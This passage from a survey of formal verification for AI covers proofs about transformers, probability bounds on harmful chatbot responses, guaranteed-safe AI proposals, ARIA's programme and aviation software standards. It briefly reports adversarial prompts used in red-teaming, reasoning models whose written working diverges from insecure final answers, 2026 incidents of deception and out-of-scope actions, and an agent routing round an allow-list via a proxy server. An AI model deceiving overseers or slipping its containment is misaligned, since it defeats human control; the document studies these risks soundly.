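A mirror-image plane also bounds the product, and in the example it equals 1.25 − t. Either plane alone allows a score of 1.75, but their average is always 1.25. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, blend the two planes separately for each product and adjust the blends step by step, much as in training a network, until the proof succeeds or time runs out. They also tried a quicker rule that picks one of the planes, which would not help in this example.

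The tests covered transformers with one to six layers that classify the sentiment of a text, and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. Each of the 1,400 tasks let the embedding of one word vary. With six layers, the method could verify robustness to a change up to 3.6 times as large as Shi's method could. With one layer, the two methods did about equally well, because looseness in the bounds accumulates with depth.

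A larger radius around a word's embedding does not necessarily cover any other word, because the embeddings of real words are isolated points and the nearest synonym may lie outside the ball. No proof is needed for replacing one word at a time. A 20-word sentence with five synonyms per word has 100 such replacements, and anyone can run the classifier on all of them. If any combination of words may change, there are about 3.7 million billion possible sentences. A proof would be valuable there, but a ball around one word does not cover those sentences.

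Researchers have also recently tried to identify which step makes the bounds loose. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, removed the looseness at the softmax. Given an interval for each score, they calculate the exact minimum and maximum of a weighted sum of the softmax outputs. These extremes always occur when each score is at either the lower or upper end of its interval. That leaves 2^K combinations for K tokens, but after sorting, only K + 1 need checking.

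They tested this on small image classifiers that use attention. The share of correctly classified images that were certified rose from 20 to 78 percent for telling zeros from ones, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.03. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. In a synthetic test, neither their method nor an earlier one certified any case with 32 or more tokens, about the length of one long sentence.

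They also proved that no method can compute tighter bounds from the score intervals alone. In the example, their method would still give a wide range of weights, from 0.32 to 0.78, because the score interval from 0.25 to 2.25 was already loose before the softmax.

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) traced the difficulty to the product of query and key. If the query and keys can all vary within boxes, finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens, so no known algorithm solves every case in practical time as the problem grows. With a fixed query, the exact worst case is easy to compute.

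Ataei also built a tighter bound that handles all the products in a head together, and tested it on the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model with about 124 million weights. When every token could move by 1 percent of its length, standard bound propagation typically overshot the worst case by more than twice the range over which the head's output could move. Ataei's bound overshot by about a tenth of that range, but took about 22 seconds per case, compared with a few hundredths of a second for the standard method.

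These bounds limit how far one attention head's output can move, but they do not determine which word GPT-2 will choose. Ataei leaves certification through several layers to future work. For the curved part of a whole layer's response, bound propagation produced bounds that were typically more than 100 times too loose.

### Proofs about small circuits

Another approach is to prove something about a circuit, a small set of connections that appears to be responsible for one behaviour, instead of the whole network. Researchers usually support claims about circuits with examples and by deleting parts of the network. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried to prove them, using the task of closing a quotation. The circuit has to score the closing mark that matches the opening one, single or double, above the other, and the test leaves out every other token in the vocabulary.

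Somani started with a toy transformer of about 8,000 weights and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. A solver proved that, for all 128 inputs, the circuit picks the right mark and irrelevant text does not affect its choice. It also proved that every connection in the circuit is needed for at least one input. This amounts to a proof of perfect accuracy on the task, but Somani notes that running all 128 inputs would show that too.

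The solver adds more when it proves that the choice survives small changes to the numbers in the last layer, since there are infinitely many of those. Once the model has no normalisation step, the certified radius has a simple formula:

radius = (score of the right mark − score of the wrong mark) / Σ|u_right − u_wrong|

Here u_right and u_wrong are the weights that turn the last layer's values into the two scores, and the sum runs over the absolute differences between corresponding weights.

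At the scale of GPT-2, the circuits found kept failing on a few prompts. A bracket-matching circuit that was exact on the 256 prompts used to find it got 247 of 256 new prompts right, and one found using 512 prompts got 255 of 256. On the third attempt, the quotation circuit missed one of 512 prompts. The bracket circuit missed none, but only because it had kept all 144 heads, so it was hardly a small circuit.

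Somani built a model that could be verified. It used sparsemax in place of softmax, which made the attention weights piecewise linear, and it had no layer normalisation, a rescaling step that involves division. In the part to be verified, a short program replaced the attention head and chose which token to read by a fixed rule, removing the product of query and key. A three-connection circuit in this altered model passed all four checks on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds.

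Somani states that the result does not show that the original model closes quotations this way. It also does not show that the circuit is right outside the 1,280 prompts, and Somani published an input outside them on which the circuit fails. The original model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right after the two attention heads that the search had first selected were switched off. It therefore has another way to reach the answer, which the proof about the circuit, though correct, leaves out.

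The solver was most useful in a side experiment on a different quotation circuit. A simple rule proposed to explain that circuit matched it on every example in a dataset, but the solver found a three-token input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, on which they differed.

### Bounds on the probability of a bad response

Chatbots draw their words at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a response to a given prompt passes a check. The method uses the model's next-token probabilities without analysing its weights, so it scales to much larger models.

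It builds a tree of possible responses. Running the model once on the prompt gives the probability of every possible first token. The method then repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished beginning and runs the model on it to get the probabilities of its continuations. The probability of a beginning is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. When a response ends or reaches a length limit, a checking program decides whether it passes. At every moment,

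lower bound = total probability of the finished responses that pass
upper bound = 1 − total probability of the finished responses that fail

Suppose that, for one prompt, responses with a total probability of 0.55 have passed, others with 0.15 have failed and the remaining 0.30 is unfinished. The true probability of passing then lies between 0.55 and 0.85. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of passing is below 0.9, so they can certify this one as risky without finishing the rest. They also proved that, for any cut-off on the probability of the beginnings left unexplored, no other order of exploring the tree needs fewer runs of the model than theirs.

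The method was applied to five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion weights. The counts below are out of 300 prompts per task. Most of the prompts wrapped a request in instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the counts do not describe ordinary use.

| Model and task | Certified risky | Certified safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, toxic text | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, toxic text | 279 | 1 | 20 |
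| Qwen3-4B, insecure code | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, insecure code | 155 | 25 | 120 |

For the largest model, the proofs mostly show that the hazard is present, which is useful to know before a release. Sampling is worse at showing this. With the same budget, a method that drew random responses certified only 34 of the toxic-text prompts as risky for Llama-3.3-70B.

A "safe" verdict still allows up to one response in ten to fail, and the checker determines what counts as a failure. The toxicity checker is itself a neural network, and a response fails if its score reaches 0.5. The privacy checker looks for 3,294 email addresses from the Enron email archive, so a response that discloses anyone else's address passes. The verdict does not cover hazards that the checker fails to recognise, because the property being verified is wrong or missing.

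The responses were also short, at most 32 tokens, because the probability of any particular response shrinks as it gets longer. Suppose the model gives the most likely next token a probability of 0.9 at every step. The most probable 32-token response then has a probability of about 0.03, but by 66 tokens that probability falls below 0.001, where the method stopped exploring in the toxicity and code tests. The search would never complete a response that long, so the lower bound would stay at zero. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search becomes unmanageably large as length increases and leave longer responses to future work.

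### Certificates from sampled prompts

These bounds are sound, meaning they hold with certainty for the given prompt, checker and length limit. A statistical certificate is weaker. To produce one, researchers draw prompts independently from a chosen probability distribution, count the failures and calculate an interval that contains the true failure rate with, say, 95 percent confidence. If none of 300 prompts fails, the rate is below about 1 percent at that confidence, by the same reasoning as for CompCert's clean runs.

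Randomized smoothing also relies on sampling, but its claim covers every image within the radius. A certificate based on sampled prompts covers only the average over the distribution, not any particular prompt. An attacker who chooses the prompt can pick one from the remaining 1 percent, where the model fails.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for defining such distributions. To test a chatbot over a whole conversation, for example, a user builds a network of harmful questions, linking those with similar meanings. The program picks a random path of three linked questions, asks the model each one in turn, and has an automatic judge rate the answers. The interval is valid only if the runs are independent, so the judge must not carry anything over from one conversation to the next.

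They used this language to certify, at 95 percent confidence, that the model Qwen3-4B has at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information under their adversarial prompts. They also reported that Qwen-VL, which reads images, gives a safe answer at most 10 percent of the time in driving scenes that involve a right turn in the rain.

Some researchers argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantee attainable for real deployments. Proofs that follow a network's calculations lose precision, do not scale, and need access to weights that companies keep secret. Some failures are also inevitable among so many possible inputs, so it is impossible to prove that there are none.

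The last point is persuasive for broad properties such as harmlessness, but it does not rule out narrower proofs, and Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER for their privacy result. Their method gives a certain bound for each sampled prompt, and only the step from those prompts to the whole distribution is statistical. Wadhwa and colleagues applied the same method to their own tasks. At 95 percent confidence, they found that at least 83 percent of the toxicity prompts in their distribution are risky for each of three models, including Llama-3.3-70B, compared with at least 14 percent for Qwen3-4B.

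### Replacing the transformer with something easier to check

Model checkers work well on automata and simple programs, so some researchers translate transformers into these forms. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) rewrite the attention of a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps running totals. They then approximate this network with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that attaches a number to each step.

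The construction mistakenly divides by the total weight in the output formula, even though each step has already turned the running total of the values into an average. For two tokens with scores of 0 and values of 1, attention gives 1 but the formula gives 0.5. Removing the final division corrects this.

The query is a harder problem because it comes from the last token. A network that reads from left to right reaches that token only at the end, so it would have to keep separate totals for every possible last token.

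The approximation also needs a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table has 2.5 billion rows and 2.5 billion columns. The method may suit small alphabets, but it is far from usable on a chatbot.

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) verify programs written in C-RASP, a small programming language designed to express what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program can check that brackets balance by counting the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It rejects the text if the closing brackets ever outnumber the opening ones, or if the totals differ at the end. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded software. An existing model checker can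 then prove, for example, that two programs accept exactly the same texts, whatever their length. Learning and checking took at most 300 seconds in total for each test program.

No algorithm can settle such questions for every C-RASP program, so the checker may fail to reach an answer. A more serious limitation is that Jiang and colleagues learn the programs from examples of accepted and rejected texts, noting that existing translations work only from idealised transformers. A proof about a learned program therefore might not hold for a trained transformer that does the same task, because nobody has proved that the two always agree.

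### How far the proofs reach

| What was proved | Largest transformer | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| the sentiment label stays the same (Liu and colleagues) | six layers | one word's embedding, within a radius |
| how far the output of one head can move (Ataei) | GPT-2 small, about 124 million weights, one head at a time | the tokens of five short texts, within a radius |
| a circuit picks the right quotation mark (Somani) | an altered model the size of GPT-2 | 1,280 prompts |
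| the probability that a short response passes a check (Wadhwa and colleagues) | 70 billion weights | one prompt at a time |

People use models of 70 billion weights, and larger ones are common. DeepSeek's V3, released with open weights at the end of 2024, has 671 billion, and companies that keep their weights secret seldom publish how many there are. The proofs that follow the calculations inside a network have not gone beyond the size of GPT-2 small, and at that size they cover only one head or one altered circuit. V3 has more than 5,000 times as many weights as GPT-2 small.

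Size is one obstacle. Another is that none of these proofs rules out deception or models acting outside their authorised scope, both of which were among the failures that developers reported in 2026.

Whether an action is within scope depends on facts outside the model's response. If someone asks a model to test the security of their own server, a command that is permitted there would be a break-in on someone else's machine. BEAVER checks only the response. One could give it a narrower rule, such as "no command addresses a machine that is not on this list", and bound the probability that one short response obeys it. But a model using tools takes many steps, and each depends on earlier tool results. If each of ten steps had a 0.9 probability of obeying the rule, given that the earlier steps had obeyed it, the whole session would obey it with a probability of only about 0.35. BEAVER's threshold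 for "safe" is 0.9.

A filter between the model and the network could enforce the same list without any proof about the model, much as the RSS distance monitor supervises a driving system that nobody can verify. But if the weights are public, users can run the model without the filter. Wadhwa and colleagues give that as a reason for analysing the model itself.

Deception is harder to specify because it depends on how a statement relates to the information available to the model, so checking the statement alone is not enough. The closest result concerns reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled this working for ten coding prompts and bounded the probability that the final answer was insecure. When the code drafted in the working passed the security check, they certified the final answer as risky in 22 percent of cases for one model and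 49 percent for another. A reviewer who read only the working would have missed these cases. The bounds show that the working and the answer diverge but not why, so they cannot distinguish deception from ordinary inconsistency.

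## Proposals to prove AI systems safe and the specification they need

The proofs about transformers concern what a model computes, but much of the harm people fear from AI comes later, when someone follows a model's advice or a machine carries out its commands. In 2024, seventeen researchers proposed a way to prove things about those consequences. They included Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who have warned about advanced AI.

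### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee with three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. In Jackson's terms, the world model is W and the safety specification is R. The verifier would therefore prove that the hazard does not occur, a step that most of the proofs described so far left to human judgement.

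The group wants proofs of safety because tests can miss failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release.

Suppose an AI system sets the gates of a reservoir once an hour, and the hazard is water running over the top of the dam. Engineers write the world model, in which rain and rivers raise the water by 0 to 10 centimetres an hour and fully open gates lower it by 12. The authority responsible for the dam then sets the specification that the level never exceeds 10 metres. When the AI system proposes a setting, the verifier calculates the highest level that could follow and approves the proposal only if that level is at most 10 metres. From there, fully open gates can always bring the water down. With the water at 9.80 metres, the AI system may close the gates for one hour, because the level can reach at most 9.90, but not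 for three hours, because it could reach 10.10.

It follows by induction that the water stays below the limit as long as the inflow stays within its range. The verifier does not inspect the AI system, which can be a neural network that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup that takes over if it is. Here the monitor would measure the inflow, and the backup would open the gates.

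People decide everything that this proof assumes. They have to choose the 10-centimetre limit from flood records, and a storm that brings 15 centimetres an hour would raise the water even with the gates fully open. They have to decide that 10 metres is safe. They also have to notice that a sudden release, which the specification permits and the backup would cause, could drown people fishing downstream.

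Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. For specifications, the scale runs from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete statement of everything humans might want in every context). The reservoir rule is at level 3, a hand-written specification of a limited property. The researchers note that engineers routinely write such rules for aircraft controllers and robots, and that this becomes harder as a system's uses become more general. They hope AI can help by finding cases that one candidate specification allows and another forbids. An AI system could find the case of the anglers, for example, but people would still have to choose between the two rules.

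### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had gone further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. Both later joined Dalrymple's group.

Their plan uses neural networks to discover useful algorithms, then replaces the networks with ordinary code that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Chips would run only code with such a proof. People would write the specifications with help from AI. AI could write the code and the proofs but not the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines. A program that short is easier to get right than Lean's kernel, which accepted a false proof in July 2026.

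In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small demonstration. A program analysed a neural network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. The researchers then proved that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Addition is easy to specify because everyone agrees on what a correct sum is.

The "only path" argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful and malicious AGI may well find.

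This argument is sound for a formal description of a finite machine, but it does not show that people can obtain the proof they need. A proof may exist but be far too long for anyone to find. The theorem also does not establish whether the formal description includes the route an attacker will take.

Their examples show how much depends on the specification. They consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. They also mention that for 15 years the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000". A proof that no missile could launch without the code might have been correct throughout that time without ruling out an unauthorised launch.

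### Objections about biology, harm and measurement

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) responds to both papers. One of its examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The rover's engineers used a formal tool to check that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

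Dickson's main target is biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that verifies, for each genetic sequence someone wants to make, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Dickson replies that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would mean simulating years of activity in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need starting data. Scientists at Google produced 1.4 petabytes by mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and at that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

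Society is no easier to model, because proving that a chatbot's answer will not misinform anyone would require knowing who will read it and where they will repeat it. Dickson adds that even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context, so it is unclear what the specification should forbid.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this, calling "harm" a vague term with disputed edge cases. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, and a rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. Engineers can substitute a measurable proxy, but an AI system that optimises hard for the proxy may satisfy it in ways that no longer prevent harm.

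*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, similarly states that safety has no single concise definition and that the harm an action causes depends on its setting. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance. The report adds that formal verification scales poorly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no mathematical form.

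Even a good model depends on measurements. If the reservoir's gauge sticks at 9.50 metres, the verifier will keep approving closed gates while the water rises. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably accurate sensors as an unsolved problem and suggest comparing several sensors. Comparison helps only to the extent that the sensors fail independently, as with the sensing systems in self-driving cars.

Dickson's last objection is that buyers may struggle to confirm that a proof applies to their own machine. A proof about a DNA synthesiser describes particular circuits, and checking that a real machine matches them could mean taking it apart. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the system at all.

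*On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes a more radical objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expects that a revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. This seems the weakest of the objections. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate enough for the conditions AI systems operate in, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. They acknowledge that physics alone is not enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

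### Bounds, conservative models and narrow tasks

Dickson portrays the proponents as expecting failure rates of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition is broader and accepts an upper bound on the probability of harm. They give a simple version in a footnote. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, and the verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps, the plan is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

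(1 − ε)^n

The reservoir system makes 8,760 hourly decisions a year, so a 99 percent chance of a safe year requires an ε of at most about one in 870,000. By the reasoning used for CompCert's clean runs, showing this from records alone would take about 300 years of hourly measurements with no reading outside the assumed range, even if the hours were independent. The formula is correct, but ε has to come from the kind of evidence that proof was meant to replace.

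The formula also assumes that the error rate is the same for the plans the AI system chooses. If the system searches millions of plans for one that scores well, and the world model wrongly approves a few harmful ones, the search may select one of those.

Another reply is to make the model conservative. Dalrymple and colleagues, who do not expect anyone to predict human behaviour accurately, propose that the world model contain a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier check the specification for all of them. This works when the set is broad enough to include what people do and narrow enough to leave the system something safe to do. In the reservoir, engineers could allow for the big storm by raising the assumed inflow limit to 15 centimetres an hour. In the worst case, the water would then rise 3 centimetres an hour even with the gates fully open, so no starting level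 would be safe for ever. RSS has a similar trade-off, because assuming that the car ahead can brake extremely hard would keep traffic from flowing normally.

A time limit preserves part of the guarantee. If the water starts at 9.28 metres or lower and the gates stay open, the worst storm can't push it above 10 metres within 24 hours. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a fixed period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

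The most persuasive reply to the objection about simulating bodies is to choose narrower tasks. A comment published with Dickson's essay argues that nobody needs to simulate a body to prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens, the example Dalrymple and colleagues give. That answers the objection but gives up part of the original aim, because such a proof would not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

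Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But an attacker needs to predict only one plan that works, whereas a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan it approves. They make a stronger, more general point that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model puts those assumptions in writing, where regulators and the public can dispute them.

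### What the reviews concluded

In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) supported work on quantitative guarantees but concluded that current methods cannot give "strong assurance about frontier system behaviours". Its planning committee included Russell, Bengio and Tegmark, and its contributors included Dalrymple, all of whom support the idea of such guarantees. Later proofs about transformers cover only small parts of the models or short responses, and have not changed that conclusion.

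The participants also named targets that seem more practical: code that AI writes, the software scaffolding around a model, and the measures that contain the model. They noted that even a guarantee covering only some modules of a system could reduce what people have to control actively.

### How ARIA's programme changed

Dalrymple had a chance to test the larger idea with public money as director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through verified "gatekeepers", like the verifier in the reservoir example.

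In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this work. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. Applications were about to close, and he thought it more likely than not that he would select nobody. His leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

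A second reason for the change, Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, was that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work into tools for modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces that the programme is moving beyond Dalrymple's leadership, and the plan names Ammann, one of his co-authors, as programme director.

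One reason for the change is that companies would build the AI component without ARIA's help, and the other is political, so neither is evidence that the original idea fails. But the change moved the programme towards problems with easier specifications. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time to return to the harder problems.

Ammann expects that, as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The programme therefore funds tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also treats Dickson's question about portability as an open problem, since an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in use. Another open problem is who should decide what risk is acceptable.

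One kind of specification in the plan limits how much a system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This avoids holding a system responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. However, a grid controller that predicts a blackout and does nothing to prevent it might also meet the specification.

### Proving the software around the model

The narrower approach treats the model as a program that might output anything. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process invoices. A small program between the agent and the company's computers checks every request and allows the agent only to read one folder and write to one ledger. Engineers can prove that this program blocks everything else, whatever sequence of requests the agent makes. The proof does not describe the model, so the model's size does not matter, and nobody has to define harm.

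The agent must also be isolated so that it cannot bypass the checking program. A formally verified operating-system kernel such as seL4 can enforce this isolation between programs on a correctly configured machine. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

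The need is practical, as the 2026 incidents at AI developers included failures of isolation that people had assumed to be in place.

These specifications are easier to write, but they can still permit the hazard. The invoice agent could pay a fraudulent bill without exceeding its rights. Another agent, allowed to contact only one approved server, could reach much of the internet without breaking the rule if that server fetches web pages on request. Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether engineers could formalise the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its legitimate purpose requires. A list of permitted files is easy to formalise, but deciding which files the purpose requires is a judgement about the task, and the proof cannot check that judgement.

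The critics accept this kind of work. Dickson considers verified code worthwhile because AI systems may soon run power plants and water treatment works. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but does not see it as a substitute for AI safety work and thinks that offering it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. The software around a model can stop it from sending data to a stranger or changing a file, but cannot stop a person from reading the model's answer and acting on it.

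## Aviation software: tracing hazards to proved requirements

Before anyone can prove an AI system safe, someone has to turn a hazard into a specification. Civil aviation has a settled procedure for this. Engineers start from what could go wrong with the aircraft and work down, level by level, to requirements precise enough to program from. At the lowest level, they are now allowed to replace some tests with proofs.

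The aviation body RTCA set out the procedure for software in DO-178C, a standard it issued in December 2011 together with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods. Regulators accept compliance with DO-178C as evidence when they certify an aircraft.

### One hazard, level by level

Engineers begin with a *functional hazard assessment*, in which they ask what would happen if each function stopped, gave wrong results or acted without a command. For example, an airliner's displays show the pilots its attitude, meaning its pitch and roll, as an artificial horizon. If both pilots' horizons froze without warning, pilots flying in cloud might follow the frozen picture into a dive, so the engineers would class the failure as catastrophic.

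The class decides how much checking the software needs:

| Failure class | Worst effect | Permitted frequency per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew barely able to cope | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | clearly reduced safety margins, a much busier crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
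| Minor | slight inconvenience or extra work | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect | none | no limit | E | 0 |

An objective is something the developer must demonstrate, for example that the source code complies with the requirements. The frequencies apply to failures of the whole system. Level A requires the most careful work, but DO-178C does not treat that work as evidence that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

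The engineers then write requirements at successive levels. For the frozen horizon they might look like this:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | both pilots see an out-of-date horizon without warning |
| System requirement | the display never shows an attitude more than 0.3 seconds old without a warning flag |
| High-level software requirement | if no complete attitude record has arrived for 0.3 seconds, the software removes the horizon and shows the flag |
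| Low-level software requirement | the function that checks on a data transfer returns "busy" if the busy bit is set, "error" if only the error bit is set, and "OK" if neither is |
| Code | a short function in C |

The upper rows are invented, but the last two are based on a function that Airbus engineers Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues published in *Formalise to automate*. The function is part of a driver for direct memory access, in which hardware copies data without going through the processor.

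DO-178C requires developers to record the links between levels in both directions. They can follow the links down to find requirements that lack code or a test, and up to find code that no requirement calls for. But a link records only that an engineer thought two items belonged together. At most levels, people still have to read the items to check Jackson's entailment, which here means that the lower items are enough to satisfy the upper one.

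Some requirements don't trace to a higher-level requirement. No system requirement mentions direct memory access, and in the published design the traceability entry for the Airbus function is "Not applicable". Under DO-178C, a requirement is *derived* if it doesn't trace directly to a higher-level requirement, or if it adds behaviour beyond what the higher level specifies.

Suppose a programmer decides that when a transfer ends in error, the software keeps the previous record and tries again. That is sensible for a moving map, but on the attitude display a persistent error would freeze the horizon, and the flag would appear only if the 0.3 seconds were counted from the last complete record rather than the last attempt. The programmer may not know that a frozen horizon is the catastrophic case, but the people who assessed the hazards do. DO-178C therefore requires developers to send derived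 requirements such as this one back to the system safety assessment.

The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) describes much of this exchange as implicit and open to interpretation under the previous version of the standard, from 1992. The tool, a guide for the agency's own engineers, advises them to look for explicit feedback from the system side on derived requirements, so an assessor should find the system side's reply on file as well as the question put to it.

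### What DO-333 asks of a proof

Testing under DO-178C is expensive. Moy and Ledinot (2013) report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. Testers derive test cases from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code they exercised. If some code never ran, a test may be missing, a requirement may be incomplete, or no requirement may call for that code.

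A proof does not run the code, so there is no execution to measure. DO-333 therefore sets other conditions. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The formal model must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the developer must justify using it for the software in question. If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the result carries over to the machine code.

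Four further activities replace the coverage measurement. Developers show that they have proved each requirement and justified every assumption behind the proofs, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver. They show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition and an input condition for every output. They check that no output depends on data it should not. Finally, they look for code that corresponds to no requirement. DO-333 leaves this search to human review or other non-formal analysis, because no practical tool can find all such code without raising too many false alarms for engineers to handle.

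The Airbus function passes the check on inputs and outputs because each of the four combinations of its two status bits has exactly one answer. Two combinations give "busy", one gives "error" and one gives "OK". Frama-C, a verification tool for C, automatically proved that the code follows these rules.

Yet the published design appears to leave a gap. According to its description of the hardware, the busy bit is clear when the transfer has finished, an error has occurred, or the channel has aborted the transfer. The error bit reports only programming errors. After an abort without a programming error, both bits are presumably clear, and the function returns "OK", which the design defines as a successful transfer. In the chain above, repeated aborts would then count as complete records, and the horizon could freeze with no flag. The real driver may detect aborts elsewhere, or the engineers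 may have simplified the example for publication.

This is a missing property, and the completeness check cannot find it because the check considers only the conditions that the requirements mention. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect missing requirements in general.

### Proofs for a flight guidance system

In 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins to show how developers could use DO-333. The resulting report, Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies*, applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation (which computes safe bounds on everything a program might do) to a single example, a flight guidance system with two channels. Such a system compares the aircraft's position and motion with what the crew wants and issues pitch and roll commands. The report aims to illustrate the evidence each method could contribute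 to certification and does not represent a complete certification effort.

An earlier study of the same kind of system gives more information about the errors found. In *Proving the Shalls* (the title refers to the word "shall" in requirements), Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl wrote the system's mode logic in a formal language. This logic decides, for example, whether the aircraft follows a heading or holds an altitude. They then translated it for a model checker and a theorem prover and checked several hundred properties, finding and correcting several errors in the process.

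These errors were in the description of what the system should do, where they are easy to correct. A model checker can find that a seemingly simple requirement, such as "pressing the heading button shall select heading mode", fails when the pilot presses two buttons at once, and someone then has to decide which button should take priority. Proof is useful at this level because it can expose inconsistencies between two statements of the same intention, the property and the mode logic.

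### Airbus and Dassault

Airbus began moving formal verification from research into its avionics teams in 2001. It has used *unit proof*, which replaces the testing of individual functions, for parts of the critical software on the A380, A400M and A350. An engineer writes a contract for each C function, stating what must be true when the function starts and what will be true when it ends. A tool then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract.

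By 2018 Airbus was extending this method to all its new avionics software. Brahmi and colleagues gave the share of verification in development costs as about 70 percent, and the aim as cutting the cost of design and unit verification by three quarters. Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues (2019), in *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering*, reported the results after two years:

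| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| C functions | 3,315 | |
| of these, proved against their contracts | about 3,265 | 98.5% |
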